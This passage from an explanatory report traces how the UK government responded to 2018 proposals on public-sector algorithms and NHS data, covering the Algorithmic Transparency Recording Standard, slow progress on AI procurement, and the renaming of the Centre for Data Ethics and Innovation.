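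The government was more definite about the NHS. The Register reported that the government had announced plans the previous week to ensure that private firms "fairly rewarded" the health service for its data. This was closer to Reform's proposal than anything in the reply about procurement, though by then Reform was one of several groups asking for it.

The government accepted that departments should keep making datasets available to algorithm developers and that the quality of published data needed to improve. Reform had made similar requests for the NHS, including a list of datasets, such as medical images, that companies could use for training. But the government neither accepted nor rejected the idea of publishing a list of its own significant algorithms, according to UKAuthority's *Government swerves MPs call for algorithm list*. It also did not address the committee's call for a minister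 to oversee the use of algorithms across departments, and it offered no new legal right to challenge decisions made by algorithms. Lamb then wrote to the Information Commissioner to ask about the regulator's role, according to Civil Service World's *Science committee chair seeks clarity on ICO's role in algorithms oversight*.

### Where the proposals stand now

The government has since adopted something close to the list it avoided in 2018. A minister's answer in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Public Sector* (2025) describes the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for publishing information about algorithmic tools. All government departments must use it for tools that significantly influence public decisions or deal directly with the public. The same rule applies to arm's-length bodies, which work at some distance from ministers, if they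 provide frontline services or deal directly with the public. Departments and other public bodies had published more than 70 records by July 2025, but it is hard to judge that number without knowing how many tools were in use.

Reform had wanted similar disclosures from every organisation using AI in the NHS. The standard probably does not achieve that, because it is compulsory only for departments and certain arm's-length bodies. It is recommended for other public authorities, which seem to include hospital trusts.

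Progress on procurement has been slower. Almost seven years after the MPs had called a procurement model urgent, the government still only planned to develop a framework for sourcing and procuring AI, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025). The report also records concerns that a few large technology companies dominate the market. Such dominance would be a problem for Reform's profit-sharing idea too, since a hospital can bargain hard only if it can turn to another company.

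Reform and the Commons committee had both proposed important roles for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In 2018 the government planned to give the centre a basis in law, and the committee wanted the centre to report to Parliament every year. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

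In the same month, the government set out its approach to regulating AI, which still relied on existing regulators, according to the *AI follow up report* of a committee that had made recommendations on the subject in 2020. This is broadly the arrangement Harwich had favoured. In 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised a lack of co-ordination, a gap the MPs had partly intended the centre to fill.
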